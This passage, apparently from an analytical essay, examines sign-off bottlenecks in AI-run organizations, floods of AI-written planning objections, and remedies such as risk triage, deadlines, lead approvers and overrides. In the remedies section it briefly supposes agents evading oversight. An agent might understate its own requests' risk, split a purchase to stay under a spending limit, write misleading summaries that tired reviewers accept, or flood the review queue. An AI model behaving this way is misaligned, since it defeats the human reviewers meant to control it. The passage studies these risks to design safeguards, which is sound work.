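Krier adds two safeguards. Owners who claim extreme prices would pay a regular charge based on those prices, and a group that blocks a project would have to compensate everyone the block harms. These could well break a deadlock by making refusal expensive, but the rich could then refuse more easily than the poor. A tribe that considers a valley sacred would have to pay to keep a power line out of it. Krier concedes a risk of "digital NIMBYism at unprecedented scale", and he excludes catastrophic dangers from bargaining. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a small experiment, partly inspired by his essay, in which agents will help people negotiate community decisions.

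In an AI-run organization, the approvers have nothing to sell, so prices are irrelevant. Agents could instead search for a plan that satisfies every approver. If the security, legal and finance departments have written down their requirements, an agent can check a thousand versions of a project against all three sets of requirements before a person sees any of them. This would help least where an approver's real objection is one she has never written down.

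### Cheaper objections

The same tools make it easier to object. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 for "policy-backed objections in minutes" to planning applications, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. Its founders want to give residents a fairer chance against developers, while critics fear that such tools could halt the planning system. Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections* also raises the concern that the service reveals little about how it works.

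*AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), a planning lawyer's commentary, reports that AI-written submissions are typically very long and contain errors of fact. Neighbours who would once have signed a single letter can now each send a slightly different one. A representative of council lawyers told the Guardian that a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to about 20, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026).

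Unlike a veto, an objection does not automatically block a decision. Haycock notes that a hundred poor arguments carry little weight, while a single good one can change a decision. But an official has to read them all to find the good one. If an application that used to attract 40 two-page objections now attracts 120 objections of 20 pages each, the official has 2,400 pages to read instead of 80. At two minutes a page, that takes two working weeks instead of less than three hours.

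How often this happens is uncertain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 countries where officials or credible outsiders linked a surge in requests to AI. The cases include consultations on local plans in Britain and public comments on environmental impact assessments in Germany. The collection can't show that AI caused the surges, and only some of those with yearly figures begin around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The increases can also be modest. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak.

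The effort of writing a complaint used to discourage weak ones, as TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’* points out, but it also discouraged good ones from people who write badly or have little time. Schmitz and colleagues find the same conflict in fees and limits, which reduce demand quickly but exclude some people with a good case, while hiring staff or redesigning the service takes longer. Limiting the number of submissions also doesn't make them shorter, and some public bodies are considering word limits to address that.

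Officials are getting AI tools too. England is testing one that summarizes householders' planning applications and gives an initial assessment, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system*. A planning officer still approves every assessment. The tool is meant to cut the average case from eight weeks to four, but no results yet show whether it can.

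Small changes in reading speed can greatly change how long a busy office takes to answer. In the simple queue model, an officer who can decide 10 cases a week and receives 9 takes a week on average to answer. If a tool lets her decide 12, the average falls to a third of a week. If longer objections reduce her capacity to 9.5, it rises to two weeks. AI could therefore easily shorten or lengthen waits at the same office.

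Applicants can cause the problem as well as objectors. North Norfolk's council warns planning applicants about "AI-driven bulking", in which a language model makes a document longer without making it more useful, according to Forecourt Trader's *Council warns artificial intelligence can hinder planning applications*. Mitchell and colleagues foresee that if developers train an AI-run organization's agents on which requests people approve, the agents may learn to write confident, oversimplified summaries that a tired person accepts.

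Companies may also use agents to check each other's work and refer doubts to a person. At the example company, ten reviewers giving three sign-offs each can handle referrals on about 17% of requests. If the checking agents referred 20% instead of 5%, because raising a doubt has no downside for them, a backlog would grow.

### Remedies, and who gains power from them

Sorting requests by stakes saves the most time. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 daily requests are dangerous, and the sorting sends people 100 requests, including 18 of the dangerous ones. If unhurried reviewers catch 80% of those 18, they stop about 14 a day. If they had to review all 2,000 requests and caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers, they would stop about three.

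The drawback is that two dangerous requests skip review every day. An agent that labels its own requests could also understate the risk, or split a $50,000 purchase into six to stay below a $10,000 limit. The company can use its spare reviewing time to look for requests that wrongly skipped review. If reviewers examined a random 200 of the 1,900 unreviewed requests each day and recognized the dangerous ones, they would find one about every five days. But whoever defines "routine" decides which actions normally go unexamined, and so may have more power than any approver.

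A deadline needs a default for requests that nobody answers in time. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, bases the deadline on how long an action can be reversed without extra cost. If the average wait for a reviewer is longer than that, the company must add reviewers, refer fewer actions, ban the action or treat unanswered requests as refused. When nobody can answer in time, the design requires refusal. Refusal is right for a large payment but wrong for a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using. It also lets an approver kill a project without giving a reason, by leaving the request unread.

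Approval by default has the opposite flaw of letting requests through unread. At the example company, this would happen to half the requests under the one-sign-off rule, and someone who wanted to hide a bad request could overload the reviewers with harmless ones. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing the agents when requests exceed that cap. Requests would still get a real review, but one agent could slow everyone else's work by flooding the queue unless each agent has its own limit.

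With one lead approver, each request needs one sign-off instead of three, so the company's ten people can decide 1,000 requests a day instead of 333. The other specialists can advise but can't block a request. The lead can settle a conflict between, say, security and finance that two separate approvers might pass back and forth for weeks. But she may dismiss a warning she doesn't understand, and anyone trying to get a request through by bribing, threatening or replacing approvers now needs to target only one person.

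An override deals with a mistaken or absent approver even faster. It is also the remedy most likely to defeat the purpose of a sign-off, because a leader who can overrule all five approvers for a dangerous system controls it alone. A company can require two people to agree to each override and record every one for the board to examine. If a leader overrides a fifth of all refusals, the board should ask whether the approvers are wrong or the leader is pushing through actions that ought to be stopped.

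Expiry dates slow the accumulation of sign-off requirements. Suppose a company adds six a year. Without expiry dates, it has 60 after ten years. If each requirement lapses after two years unless renewed, and managers renew half of those due, the total levels off at about 24. If they renew 95% because nobody wants the blame for dropping one, the total keeps growing towards 240, so the dates achieve little for decades. Expiry also favours whoever controls the agenda. A leader who could never win a vote to abolish a check might get rid of it by leaving its renewal off the list.

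The few sign-offs on actions that could do irreversible harm or give one person control over everyone else should therefore have no override and no expiry date. They need not slow the company much, since five such requests a day with five sign-offs each would use 25 of its 1,000 daily sign-offs.
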